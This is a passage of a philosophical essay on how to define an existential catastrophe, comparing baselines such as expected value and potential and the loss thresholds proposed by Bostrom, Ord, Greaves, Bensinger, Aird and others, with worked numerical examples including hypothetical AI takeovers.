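Bostrom shows that reducing existential risk is worth more than speeding up progress, but he leaves out a third option, which is making the future slightly better in some lasting way. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) points out that nobody has shown reducing existential risk to be better than making other lasting improvements. He concludes that people who accept the astronomical waste argument should care about trajectory changes in general, of which existential catastrophes are one kind. In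 a later comment, he recommended thinking about AI in terms of technology and culture becoming locked in for the long term, rather than classing it with global catastrophes.

Whether small improvements can compete with reducing extinction risk depends on how long they last. *Past and future trajectory changes* counts something as a trajectory change only if its effects are "sticky". Extinction is permanent, while a better constitution or wiser values might disappear within a few centuries, a tiny fraction of a billion years. Suppose one project would lower the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point, and another would have a 10% chance of making the whole future 1% better. The second has about ten times the expected value, even though missing out on that improvement would be far too small a loss to meet Bensinger's threshold for an existential catastrophe. But if the chance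 of a lasting improvement were below 1%, the first project would be better.

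## A fraction of what: realised value, expected value or potential

The same event can remove half of the future's value or nine tenths of it, depending on which future we use as the baseline. The baseline could be the future that would otherwise have happened (realised value), the average of the futures that might have happened (expected value), or the best future humanity could have reached, which is one meaning of "potential". The choice determines *A* in the formula for the loss fraction, *L* = (*A* − *B*) / (*A* − *E*).

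### Definitions by potential

Most authors define existential catastrophe as a loss of potential. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, says an existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of Earth's intelligent life or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord's book *The precipice* (2020), as quoted by Convergence Analysis, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord doesn't mention extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left.

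Greaves treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent, but an event can meet one and not the other. Bostrom counts every premature extinction, even one that is fairly benign on some theories of value. He adds that an existential catastrophe need not be bad overall, because it might prevent a worse one. Where humanity survives and develops mature technology, he considers how much value it achieves, and calls the future "dismally" flawed if that is only a small part of what it could have achieved. Ord is about as strict. In any existential catastrophe, he writes, "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains".

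Neither author defines potential precisely, and Ord leaves it open on purpose. The simplest reading is the value of the best future still possible. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) interpret Bostrom this way in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, as comparing humanity with "the most optimistic potential we could reach". They point out that, on this reading, failing to achieve an enormous improvement would itself be a catastrophe. Ord similarly claims in his book that permanently locking in the present state of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe if our potential is far greater.

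### Why potential can't mean the best future still possible

Greaves tests this reading with a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out. People have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. If they succeeded, they might still achieve the best future that was possible before the takeover. If we measure loss by the best future still possible, the takeover therefore causes little or no loss, yet it is exactly the sort of event that people who worry about existential risk want to prevent.

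Greaves also doubts that any event could make a good future strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. It makes more sense to weight each future by its probability, which gives expected value, than to ignore the remote ones. If we ignored futures with a probability below 2%, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape would be a catastrophe, while one with a 3% chance would involve no loss.

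Another suggestion, which Ord considers in a note to his book, is to measure potential by how well things would go on average if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves objects that many catastrophes consist in people failing to follow that course. A dictator is part of humanity, and his best course would presumably be to give up power. If we assume that he will, his takeover again reduces potential only slightly. If we idealise only his subjects' conduct, we need a rule for deciding whose conduct to idealise in every other case.

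Cotton-Barratt and Ord used a similar dictatorship to criticise Bostrom's definition. Denying that it is an existential catastrophe seems wrong, because we have the same reasons to avoid it as we have to avoid existential catastrophes. But if we call it one and people later escape, the supposedly permanent loss turns out to be temporary. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

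Suppose the future has an expected value of 50 before the takeover, and life under the regime is worth no more than extinction, which we set at 0. If people have a 1% chance of escaping, and escape would restore the original prospects, the expected value after the takeover is 0.5, a loss of 99%. If people do escape, expected value returns to 50. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a rise an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better. The origin of life on Earth may be another example.

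An event can remove most of the future's expected value without changing the most likely future. Suppose we have a 99% chance of a future worth 1 and a 1% chance of a future worth 1,000, for an expected value of 10.99. Closing off the unlikely future reduces this to 1, a loss of 91%. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one commenter doubted that losing a small chance of settling the galaxy would be a catastrophe, even if that chance carried much of the expected value. Another replied that Bostrom had exactly this kind of loss in mind, even if billions of people went on to live good lives.

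### Greaves's formula

Greaves thinks that potential, properly understood, is just expected value, and that it is less confusing to say so. In plain notation, her test is that an event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

EV(now) − EV(if *C*) > *α* × [EV(now) − EV(if *X*)]

EV(now) is the expected value of the world on present evidence, which is the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probabilities. EV(if *C*) is the same average on the supposition that *C* happens. *X* is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity, so the bracket on the right is the drop in expected value that extinction would cause. The number *α* is a large fraction below 1, which Greaves leaves vague because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague.

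Suppose we have a 60% chance of a future worth 100, a 30% chance of one worth 10, and a 10% chance of early extinction, worth 0. The expected value is 63. A war would change the three probabilities to 20%, 40% and 40%, reducing the expected value to 24. The war removes 39 of the 63 that extinction would remove, which is 62% of the expected value of humanity's future. The war is an existential catastrophe if *α* is 0.5 but not if *α* is 0.9.

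Dividing both sides by the bracket gives *L* > *α*, so *α* is the threshold *t*. But in the earlier formula *A* was the value if the event did not happen, while EV(now) also includes futures in which it does. This slight change in definition has a large effect when the event is already likely.

Suppose the future would be worth 10 if AI took over and 100 if it didn't. For someone who gives the takeover a 10% chance, EV(now) is 91, and the takeover would remove 89% of it. For someone who gives it a 90% chance, EV(now) is 19, and the takeover would remove 47%. With a threshold of 50%, the optimist would call the takeover an existential catastrophe and the pessimist would not, although they disagree only about how likely it is. If they measured the loss against the future without a takeover, both would get 90%. That seems a better way to classify a possible AI takeover, since its probability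 shouldn't affect how bad it would be.

### Extinction as the zero point

We can't take a fraction of the future's value without deciding what counts as zero value. The numbers in the formula are like temperatures in Celsius, where 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 because the zero is arbitrary. Differences in value don't depend on where we set the zero, so if we add 1,000 to the value of every possible world, both sides of Greaves's inequality stay the same.

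Extinction is a sensible baseline because people introduced the concept of existential catastrophe to cover other outcomes that are about as bad. With this baseline, a future worse than extinction loses more than 100% of the expected value. If the expected value is 20 and extinction is worth 0, an event that led to a future worth −20 would lose 40, which is 200% of what extinction would lose.

The baseline works only if extinction would be very bad. Some people deny that it would be, because they give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, because of what humans do to other animals, or because they hold person-affecting views. Suppose the future of humanity has an expected value of −100, with extinction still at 0 and *α* at 0.5. The right-hand side of the inequality is then −50. An event that changed nothing would count as an existential catastrophe, because its drop of 0 is more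 than −50, but extinction would not, because its drop is −100.

Greaves accepts that people with such views need a different benchmark. Someone who objects to humanity only because of its effects on animals could use the value of human lives alone as the benchmark. Even people who don't think extinction is bad may want a word for a permanent, miserable dictatorship.

### Realised value

We could also leave probabilities out and define an existential catastrophe by how much value an event actually destroyed. Greaves considers this definition reasonable, although other authors have rarely used it. Under it, a dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe if it lasted, but not if it collapsed after ten years. Nobody could be sure at the time which it was, but people could still estimate the risk and try to reduce it.

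Ordinary actions could also be existential catastrophes if we judge by realised value. In Greaves's example, someone helps a stranger across the road. The slight delay changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later one of those people establishes a permanent world dictatorship. Helping the stranger would then count as an existential catastrophe. This sounds absurd, but it has no practical consequences, because walking past was just as likely to lead to disaster.

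If we counted only the harm contained in the event itself to avoid the absurdity, we would rule out nearly every real existential catastrophe, because most of the loss comes from what would have happened over the following millions of years. Greaves suggests requiring a fairly predictable link between the event and the loss, but once we require that, it's simpler to use expected value.

Expected value has the opposite problem of counting some disasters that never happened. President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between a third and a half. If such a war would have ended humanity, the start of the crisis removed that share of the future's expected value. This is well above Bensinger's 10%, even though the war never came. The war might well have left survivors who rebuilt, in which case the figure would be lower.

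The same question came up in another online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. One commenter, judging by what people could have known at the time, argued that a past event with a high probability *P* of ending humanity had removed the proportion *P* of all future expected value. Another, judging by how things had turned out, doubted that most of the expected value had been lost.

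We would ordinarily call the Cuban missile crisis a near miss rather than a catastrophe, which fits realised value better than expected value. But anyone deciding what to prevent has only probabilities to work with.

### How the comparison changes the verdict

Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 and extinction 0, and humanity has a one in five chance of reaching the best future and otherwise dies out. The expected value of the future is then 20. Now suppose an event permanently fixes the future's value at 10, perhaps because a stable world government prevents both extinction and most kinds of progress. The event halves the expected value, but leaves the world 90% short of the best possible future. With a threshold of 60%, the event is an existential catastrophe if loss is measured against the best possible future, but not if it is measured against the prior expected value.

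If we measure realised value, the fraction lost depends on how lucky humanity would have been without the event. The event destroyed 90% of the value if humanity would otherwise have reached the best future, but if humanity would otherwise have died out, the event saved it and nothing was lost.

| Value at which the event fixes the future | Change in expected value (from 20) | Shortfall from the best future (100) |
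|---|---|---|
| −20 | loss of 200% | 120% |
| 0 (extinction) | loss of 100% | 100% |
| 10 | loss of 50% | 90% |
| 20 | none | 80% |
| 40 | gain of 100% | 60% |

The last row shows how far the two measures can diverge. Fixing the future at 40 doubles its expected value but permanently rules out 60% of the best future's value. This event is an existential eucatastrophe by Greaves's definition, which is a rise in expected value at least comparable to the future's previous expected value.

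Expected value is the better guide if the only choice is whether to accept such an event. Turning down a certain 40 for a 20% chance of 100 would be a mistake for anyone maximising expected value. The shortfall from the best future is still useful because it shows how much people would give up by settling too early. If a few more decades of work could raise the chance of the best future from 20% to 50%, it would be better to wait than to accept 40 now.

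Bensinger's two examples don't depend on this choice. If value is proportional to the number of galaxies, losing 10% of them lowers the value of the best future from 100 to 90 and the expected value of the future from 20 to 18. Both fall by 10% because the loss removes the same proportion of value from every future in which humanity settles space. The measures differ only when an event changes which future we get.

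The wording of his survey question does depend on which baseline is used. A future worth 40 is "drastically less than it could have been" compared with the best possible future, but a great success compared with the expected one.

### Learning of a catastrophe

Greaves's formula also requires us to decide what it means to suppose that an event happens. She illustrates the difficulty with a case called "Secret lock-in", in which a dictatorship takes over the world and makes most people's lives grim. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows this. Then the rest of humanity discovers that the regime is permanent.

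The discovery is terrible news, but the catastrophe seems to have happened earlier, when the regime took over. Whether the formula gives this result depends on how we calculate EV(if *C*) when *C* is the discovery. Suppose people thought before the discovery that there was a 10% chance the regime was permanent. If a permanent regime is worth 0 and a future in which it falls is worth 100, then EV(now) is 90.

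One method is conditioning, which keeps only the possible worlds in which people find convincing evidence that the regime is permanent and scales up their probabilities to total 100%. The regime is permanent in nearly all of those worlds, so the expected value falls from 90 to almost 0. The discovery itself therefore has a loss fraction of nearly 100% and counts as an existential catastrophe.

The other method is called imaging. For each possible world, we ask what would have happened if people had found the evidence, changing only what the discovery would have caused. Finding evidence doesn't make a regime permanent, so the regime can still fall in 90% of cases, even though the evidence is misleading in them. The expected value remains 90, and the loss fraction is zero.

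Greaves prefers imaging because it distinguishes a catastrophe from evidence of one. She admits that conditioning would do little practical harm. We can't reduce the chance of discovering that the regime is permanent without also reducing the chance of discovering that it isn't, so nobody would have reason to spend money preventing the discovery.

Even with imaging, the loss fraction of a takeover depends on how we describe the event. Suppose that, on the evidence at the time, any such regime had a 10% chance of being permanent. The loss is then 10% of the expected value before the takeover if we describe the event as "a dictatorship takes over", but 100% if we describe it as "a permanent dictatorship takes over". Anyone who uses present evidence must therefore say exactly which event they mean.

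Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective probabilities instead. The regime's real chance of lasting is close to 100% whether or not anyone knows it, so the loss occurs at the takeover, not at the discovery. But if the laws of physics fix everything in advance, the objective probability of what actually happens is always 100%, and no event changes the expected value. Greaves therefore considers chances at a higher level, such as the chance that a coin lands heads or that a government falls. Because it is unclear which level to use, she leans towards probabilities based on evidence.

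### When to take the measurement

Expected value changes over time, so the same event can have different loss fractions at different dates. If a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone knew it, the expected value calculated in 2023 would already account for the takeover. Assuming in 2023 that the takeover had happened would not change that expected value, so its loss fraction would be zero. Greaves's most direct solution is to use the probabilities from just before the takeover.

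If each loss is measured from just before it happens, a later loss can count as an existential catastrophe even when it is small compared with what humanity originally had. In the dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape, the takeover reduced the expected value from 50 to 0.5. If the chance of escape later disappears, the expected value falls from 0.5 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as another existential catastrophe because it removes most of what remained, although it removes only 1% of what humanity had before the takeover.

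Small losses can also add up without any of them reaching the threshold. Ten successive losses of 9% each, all below Bensinger's 10%, would leave 39% of the original expected value. To assess the whole series, we would have to treat it as one event and compare expected value at the end with expected value at the beginning.

Greaves's preferred definition requires an event to permanently remove a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in constant torture and have no descendants. After 2200, life returns to normal. With enough victims, this could lower the expected value of the future as much as extinction would. She suggests excluding this case because the cases that worry people in practice affect the whole of the future. Excluding it helps focus research on those cases, but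 doesn't make the torture any less bad.

### Value created by aliens and other species

The value of humanity's future does not include the lives of aliens who would live the same way with or without us. MichaelA (2020), in *Existential risks are not just about humanity*, considers including them by defining an existential catastrophe as the loss of the long-term potential for value in the universe. Like Greaves, he rejects this because human extinction might then not count as one. He accepts that, as a result, an existential catastrophe might not be very bad for the universe as a whole.

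If aliens would move into our part of the universe after we died out, an AI takeover could be far worse than a pandemic that killed everyone. Suppose humanity would create value worth 100 there, and aliens would create 60 in our absence. The loss from extinction would then be 40. If AI systems took over the region, created nothing of value there and kept the aliens out, the loss would be 100, or 250% of the loss from extinction.

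Another intelligent species might also evolve on Earth. Commenting on Greaves's paper, Vasco Grilo argues that human extinction would then not be a permanent loss. He estimates a 0.05% chance that no such species would appear after an asteroid impact like the one 66 million years ago. He assumes that one would take 132 million years to evolve on average and that Earth will remain habitable for a billion years.

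That average is mostly guesswork, since intelligence like ours has evolved on Earth only once. Bostrom calls the evolution of a replacement "very far from certain", particularly if the great apes died out with us. He adds that a new species might lack the qualities we value. Grilo himself makes an exception for hostile AI, which would probably prevent any later species from gaining control of the future.

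### Value created by AI

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so the value created by an AI that replaced humans would count. Ord, as MichaelA quotes him, focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. He says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we create.

If a human future would be worth 100 and AI successors with rich and happy lives would create a future worth 95, replacing us with them loses 5% of the value. By Bensinger's standard that isn't an existential catastrophe, even if the AI took control against our wishes. This is true only from an impartial point of view, because someone who cares more about humans than about other beings with equally good lives would put the loss higher.

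The value of a future in which AI systems replace us depends greatly on whether they are conscious. Bostrom describes one in which the machines that replace us have no experiences. It could be extremely wealthy, but nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. He classifies this as a flawed future and not as extinction, because the machines are still intelligent life from Earth in his sense. He would classify the future similarly if the machines were conscious but much less happy than they could have been. Ord gives a related example in which people choose to replace themselves with machines that can't feel, without realising how much less valuable the machines are.

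We may have to decide before we know whether such machines are conscious. Expected value lets us include that uncertainty in the loss. Suppose a human future would be worth 100, and the AI's future has a 50% chance of being worth 95 and a 50% chance of containing no experience and being worth nothing. The AI's future then has an expected value of 47.5, so replacing the human future with it would lose 52.5% in expectation, although the realised loss would be either 5% or 100%.

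## Which loss fraction counts: thresholds from 5% to 90%

Whether a loss of 52.5% is an existential catastrophe depends on the threshold *t*, for which people have proposed values from 5% to 90%. Much of the debate took place in June 2021 in the comments on Bensinger's survey results, mainly between Bensinger, Linch Zhang and Michael Aird, who had written Convergence Analysis' clarification of the term the year before.

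### The 2021 exchange about "drastically"

Zhang asked how large a "large fraction" of the future had to be. Zhang thought that some people who care about the long term might regard achieving 90% of the possible value as basically a win, and that some respondents might have taken "drastically less" to mean a loss of more than 30% or 50%. Bensinger agreed that achieving 90% would be a win, because humanity would have survived some of the risks it now faces, but he still called it an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's 2002 definition covers outcomes that "drastically curtail" humanity's potential, and Bensinger thought losing 10% of it qualified.

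Aird guessed that most people understood "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of the vast majority of our potential, for instance by reducing the expected value of the future to 10% or less of what it could have been. On that reading, the loss must be at least 90%, whereas Bensinger required only 10%. Aird would have called a 10% loss a "non-existential trajectory change". He quoted Ord's remark that very little of our potential remains after an existential catastrophe, and concluded that Bensinger's reading was unusual, or at least inconsistent with Ord's, though he was less sure whether it was inconsistent with Bostrom's.

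Bensinger accepted this. He called his own definition "nonstandard" and said it was perhaps good that he had left it out of the survey, since respondents had probably had something closer to Ord's meaning in mind. He then found more evidence against his definition in Bostrom's 2012 paper. Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation (mature technology but only a small fraction of the possible value) and subsequent ruination (a promising state that humanity later ruins). A mature civilisation that permanently keeps 90% of the value fits none of the four. Bensinger inferred that the division makes sense only if every existential catastrophe leaves at most a small fraction of the value.

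Some of the disagreement may come from Bostrom's change of wording from "curtail" in 2002 to "destruction" in 2012. Cutting a tenth off something might count as curtailing it, but hardly as destroying it. Aird, however, read even "drastically curtail" as leaving much less than half, though he said Ord's book might have influenced him.

Bensinger still found a low threshold more useful. He suggested he might need a new term, such as "hyperastronomical catastrophe", for events that reduce the total value of the future by 5% or more. Aird was reluctant to name the range from 5% to 90%, because other ranges would then need names too. He preferred to say "trajectory change" and add the rough size of the loss. The two categories aren't quite the same, since Bensinger's would include extinction. Still, Aird's solution seems better, because "a trajectory change that loses 10%" is more informative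 than any new name would be.

### Other proposed thresholds

In a footnote, Greaves suggests 90% for the threshold, which she calls *α*, and adds that 50% would also be reasonable.

In November 2021, Zhang asked how much money would be worth spending to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. Zhang first defined an existential catastrophe as anything that permanently left humanity with less than 90% of what an optimal future would contain, a threshold close to Bensinger's, but then settled on 50%.

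Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Bensinger worked, has used a related standard in a prediction market. In Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, people bet on why AI with general abilities like ours might turn out acceptably. Under the rules, an outcome is "okay" if it achieves at least 20% of the "maximum attainable cosmopolitan value" and people now alive don't die or suffer another awful fate. The maximum is what humanity would get from an AI that correctly carried out our "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what we would want if we knew more and had thought for longer.

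This is a standard for success, and a future can fail it without a large loss of value. If an AI killed everyone alive and then created the best possible future, the outcome would not be okay, although *L* would be close to zero from an impartial point of view. Yudkowsky called the 20% "arbitrary and personal" when someone questioned it. Given how bad the prospects looked to him, he would accept an outcome above that level, and would keep looking for a better one if the best available was much lower. Someone more hopeful would presumably set a higher threshold.

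| Author and place | Loss required | Measured against | Does losing 10% qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, survey comments, June 2021 | More than 0.1%; 10% is "clear" | The future's total value | Yes |
| Bensinger, same comments, for his new term | 5% | The future's total value | Yes |
| Zhang, first suggestion, November 2021 | More than 10% | An optimal future | Only just fails |
| Zhang, revised definition, same month | More than 50% | What life from Earth could otherwise achieve | No |
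| Greaves, footnote on *α*, 2023 | 90%, or 50% | Expected value | No |
| Yudkowsky's market on Manifold | More than 80% | The maximum attainable | No |
| Aird, survey comments, June 2021 | About 90% | Expected value | No |
| Ord, *The precipice*, 2020 | No number; "very little remains" | Potential | No |
| Bostrom on flawed realisation, 2012 | No number; only a small fraction achieved | What humanity could have achieved | No |

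The percentages are only roughly comparable because they use different baselines. Suppose a future has an expected value of 20 and a best possible value of 100. An event that fixed the value at 15 would fall short of Yudkowsky's 20%. But it would remove only a quarter of the expected value, so it would not be an existential catastrophe even at Greaves's lower figure.

*The precipice* supports placing Ord near the top of the range. It divides existential catastrophes into a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world with civilisation in a terrible form, "with little or no value". A flourishing civilisation that had lost a tenth of its galaxies doesn't resemble any of these.

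### The case for a high threshold

Bensinger himself suggested a reason someone might want a high threshold. The word "existential" suggests a threat to humanity's existence, so people will expect an outcome about as bad as extinction. Greaves also bases her definition on a comparison with extinction. A 90% loss fits that expectation well. A 50% loss is already a stretch because it is only half as bad as extinction, and a loss at Bensinger's threshold is a tenth as bad.

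The word "existential" alone can't settle the threshold, though. Greaves acknowledges that some people would object to using it for any catastrophe that humanity survives, because such cases aren't obviously about anything's existence. She has some sympathy with them but keeps the word for continuity. She also suggests replying that the existence of a flourishing future is at stake. But a future with either 18 billion or 2 billion galaxies in good use is flourishing, so her reply, taken literally, would exclude some losses of 90% as well as those of 10%.

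William Kiely went further in answering another of Zhang's questions, *How would you define "existential risk?"* (2021). It felt wrong to him to say that an existential catastrophe had happened if the future was still "mind-bogglingly good", however far it fell short of the best. He therefore based his threshold on how much value is still attainable. He counted a future as astronomically good if it was worth more than 10³⁰ units, where a year in the lives of the billion happiest people of 2020 is worth 10⁹ units. Under his definition, no existential catastrophe has occurred as long as humanity can still reach that level.

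Kiely's proposal avoids the problem with counting the amount lost, because a short delay in settling space still leaves far more than 10³⁰ units. But the bar is low. On Bostrom's assumption, the Milky Way's 250 billion stars could each support 10 billion biological humans. If those people were as happy as Kiely's billion, they would produce 2.5 × 10³⁰ units in a billion years, so AI systems could take every other galaxy without causing an existential catastrophe. On Bostrom's figures for simulated minds, a single star could support 10²⁵ of them, and they would meet the bar in 100,000 years. AI systems could then take everything outside the solar system. Kiely could raise the bar, but the right amount would still depend on what kind of lives the future contained.

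The same intuition was behind the challenge to Yudkowsky's 20%. The challenger asked why 20% should be okay but not 0.00002%, since a future with the smaller share would still feel great to humanity. That share is about 4,000 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. Someone replied that both amounts seem infinite to us now, but that people who had reached the smaller one would feel the lack of a million times more. Another commenter compared the smaller share to surviving Russian roulette while holding a losing lottery ticket. The comparison works well for someone thinking about their own life, but from an impartial point of view, if value is linear, the lottery prize is nearly all the good lives that anyone could ever have lived.

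A better argument for a high threshold is that it makes existential catastrophes nearly equal in size, which helps in deciding how much to spend on preventing them. Zhang was tentatively comfortable with spending about $100 million for each 0.01 percentage points of existential risk removed, provided the estimate of the reduction was reliable. But one commenter pointed out that such a price is underspecified if some existential catastrophes are much worse than others.

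Leaving aside futures worse than extinction, the largest possible loss is 100%. The worst existential catastrophe is then about 1.1 times as bad as the mildest if the threshold is 90%, twice as bad if it is 50%, and ten times as bad if it is Bensinger's 10%. At his threshold, if $100 million could buy a small reduction in the chance of losing everything or an equal reduction in the chance of losing a tenth, both would lower the probability of existential catastrophe equally, though the first would prevent ten times the expected loss. Anyone who wants to compare projects by that probability alone has good reason to prefer a 90% threshold.

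Bensinger mentioned another possible reason to exclude medium-sized losses, which is that very few events might cause them. If so, excluding them would help listeners appreciate how bad the remaining cases are. But if medium-sized losses are rare, including them barely changes the average loss. Suppose 95% of the probability of losing more than a tenth of the future comes from events that destroy 98% of it, and the other 5% from events that destroy 20%. The average loss is then 94%. A listener who took "existential catastrophe" to mean something close to extinction would be nearly right even with a threshold of 10%.

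In reply to Linch, Aird similarly doubted that risk estimates would change much if the threshold moved from 75% to 99%. He thought the ambiguity of "potential" mattered more. Both of his thresholds are high, however, so his guess doesn't directly apply to a move from 75% to 10%.

### The case for a low threshold

Bensinger found it odd to say that losing 40% of the future's value isn't an existential catastrophe. He had wanted to distinguish a 40% loss from a 0.4% loss much more often than a 90% loss from a 40% loss, and he asked for cases where Ord or others had found the distinction between 40% and 90% illuminating. Aird replied but didn't give any. He believed Ord wanted to focus on losses above 90% but wasn't certain why.

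Bensinger's comparison relies on ratios. A 40% loss is a hundred times as large as a 0.4% loss, while a 90% loss is only 2.25 times as large as a 40% loss. In percentage points, however, the gap between 40% and 90% is larger (50 points) than the gap between 0.4% and 40% (39.6 points).

Which measure is right depends on the decision. For a funder who can reduce the probability of any one event by a percentage point, ratios matter, and preventing the 40% loss is worth a hundred times as much as preventing the 0.4% loss. If an AI takeover were already certain and people could only limit its extent, differences would matter, and bringing the loss down from 90% to 40% would save more than bringing it down from 40% to 0.4%. People mostly use the concept of existential catastrophe to decide which risks deserve attention, so Bensinger's ratios seem the better guide.

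He also argued that there is no sharp difference between losing 40% of value and losing 90%, either in the practical consequences or in the kinds of events that cause such losses. For deaths, though, he sometimes wanted to distinguish sharply between a disaster that kills 40% of people and one that kills 90%, because extinction or permanent collapse seems much more likely to follow when 90% die. He added that he had spent much less time than Ord on the full range of scenarios.

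A takeover by AI might involve a jump of this sort. If AI systems controlled most of the reachable galaxies, they might be strong enough to take the rest later, whereas humanity could probably defend itself if it controlled 90% of them. But the expected loss already includes this risk. If AI systems took 60% of the galaxies and then had an even chance of taking the others, the expected loss would be 80%. The risk of a second takeover increases the expected loss from the first, but it doesn't single out any particular loss of value as the threshold.

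Bensinger's argument supports, at most, a threshold somewhere between 0.4% and 40%, and his 5% and 10% are round numbers within that range. The lack of a jump between 40% and 90% doesn't justify a threshold of 10%, because there is no jump between 5% and 15% either.

Another argument for a low threshold is that a small permanent loss can be worse than a small risk of extinction, as in the world government example. That is a good reason to prevent such losses, but whether to call them existential catastrophes is a separate question. Convergence Analysis likewise notes that "non-existential" does not mean "not important". In the exchange with Bensinger, Aird considered the question of which sizes of loss people should work on open, and leaned only against concentrating on losses below 1%. He thought Beckstead and the philosopher William MacAskill were less confident than Ord that the largest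 losses should come first.

Whether a loss is called an existential catastrophe can affect what people work on. Someone who follows Maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, gives no weight to losses below the threshold. If the threshold is 90%, they will ignore a loss of 17 billion galaxies out of 20 billion. Avoiding this requires either a lower threshold or a more complex rule than Maxipok.

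### Whether a sharp line can be right

If 20 billion galaxies are within reach and a loss must exceed 10% to be an existential catastrophe, losing two billion galaxies is not one, but losing two billion and one is. That is hard to believe, because one more galaxy changes almost nothing. But the same reasoning seems to apply to each galaxy from the first to the last, which would mean that even losing all of them is not a catastrophe. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet if you keep removing grains, eventually there is no heap left.

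Greaves thinks *α* should be vague, since the concept it belongs to is vague too. As with most ordinary words, we can call one person tall and another short without knowing exactly where tallness begins. Similarly, losing one galaxy is clearly not an existential catastrophe and extinction clearly is, but informed people may disagree about losses in between.

This answers the paradox well enough, but Bensinger was wrong to call a 10% loss a "clear" existential catastrophe, because informed people disagree about it. Aird, who had studied the definitions closely, thought most people wouldn't count it as one.

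Vagueness also causes problems when someone asks for a probability. Bensinger deliberately left "drastically" undefined because he expected most AI catastrophes to destroy over 98% of the future's value, so choosing between 50% and 80% would make little difference. He later said he might give a number instead, to make expected value calculations easier. Zhang wanted the question asked at some of the levels 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%, though probably not at all five in one survey, because earlier questions would influence later answers.

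A survey's threshold has to be the same for everyone who answers, but it doesn't have to be the correct boundary of the concept. Using such a threshold to make decisions causes problems. For example, someone who cared only about keeping the loss below 10% would choose a project that reduces a guaranteed loss from 10.1% to 9.9% over one that reduces a guaranteed loss from 90% to 11%, although the second would save about 400 times as much.

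For this reason Zach Stein-Perlman, also replying to Linch, would rather talk directly about losing expected value than use the yes-or-no category. Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, losing the tiny value left after one existential catastrophe counts as another, and he didn't want it to.

He suggested that a precise definition, if we needed one, might require expected value to fall by at least one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. He doubted that this would be useful, and a simple case supports him. Suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity survives and 0 if it dies out. If the chance of survival is 90%, the expected value is 90 and the standard deviation is 30, so an event has to remove at least a third of the expected value to qualify. If the chance is 20%, the expected value is 20 and the standard deviation is 40. Extinction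 would then lower expected value by only half a standard deviation, so it would not count as an existential catastrophe.

Zhang's alternative for the survey was to ask what fraction of the future's value people expected to be lost. To calculate it, we multiply each possible loss by its probability and add the results:

expected loss = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + …

A forecaster might assign a 10% chance to losing everything and a 20% chance to losing a quarter of the future. The forecaster's probability of existential catastrophe is then 10% if the threshold is 50%, and 30% if the threshold is 10%. The expected loss is 15% (10% plus 5%) under either threshold. Expected loss doesn't depend on a threshold, and the certain loss of a single galaxy adds only 0.000000005% to it if value is linear.

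A certain loss of 15% and a 15% chance of extinction have the same expected loss, but they call for different precautions, and people who especially want to avoid the worst outcomes will not regard them as equally bad. Estimating expected loss also requires forecasters to put a number on the value of every kind of future, which is harder than judging whether a future would be drastically worse. And they need to agree on a baseline, since ordinary human failings could account for a large expected loss if the comparison is with the best possible future. Expected loss is still the better number for comparing projects, and reporting the probability of extinction next to it would restore much of the information it leaves out.

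### One galaxy and 10% against the thresholds

Bensinger's first example holds at every proposed threshold. One galaxy in 20 billion is a billion times smaller than even his 5% threshold, and it would reach 5% only if 20 or fewer equally valuable galaxies were reachable. It is also far below the 0.1% that he said was not quite enough.

His second example holds only at his own thresholds. A loss of exactly 10% is just below Zhang's first threshold and well below all the others. If value is proportional to the number of galaxies, an existential catastrophe requires the loss of 10 billion galaxies under Greaves's lower figure and 18 billion under Aird's, while Yudkowsky's standard allows the loss of up to 16 billion.

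This count is weak evidence about where the threshold ought to be, because only a few people have given numbers, they had read some of the same books, and hardly any of them argued for their figure. It is better evidence about what the term means to the people who use it, and Bensinger had already conceded the point about usage. He originally wanted to contrast a loss that is huge in amount with one that is huge as a share, and he didn't need a figure as low as 10% to do that. Losing 95% of the reachable galaxies would have made the same contrast and exceeded every numerical threshold in the table.

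## When losing a share of resources is not losing that share of value

Losing 10% of the reachable galaxies removes 10% of the future's value only if two premises hold. One is linear value, the view that twice the resources, equally well used, are worth twice as much. The other is that people would use the galaxies they kept exactly as well as they would have used them without the loss. If value is linear, the loss fraction is

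*L* = 1 − (*k* / *N*) × *q*

where *N* is the number of galaxies humanity would have had and *k* is the number it keeps. The factor *q* measures how well people use them. It is the average value they get from a galaxy after the event, divided by what they would have got without it.

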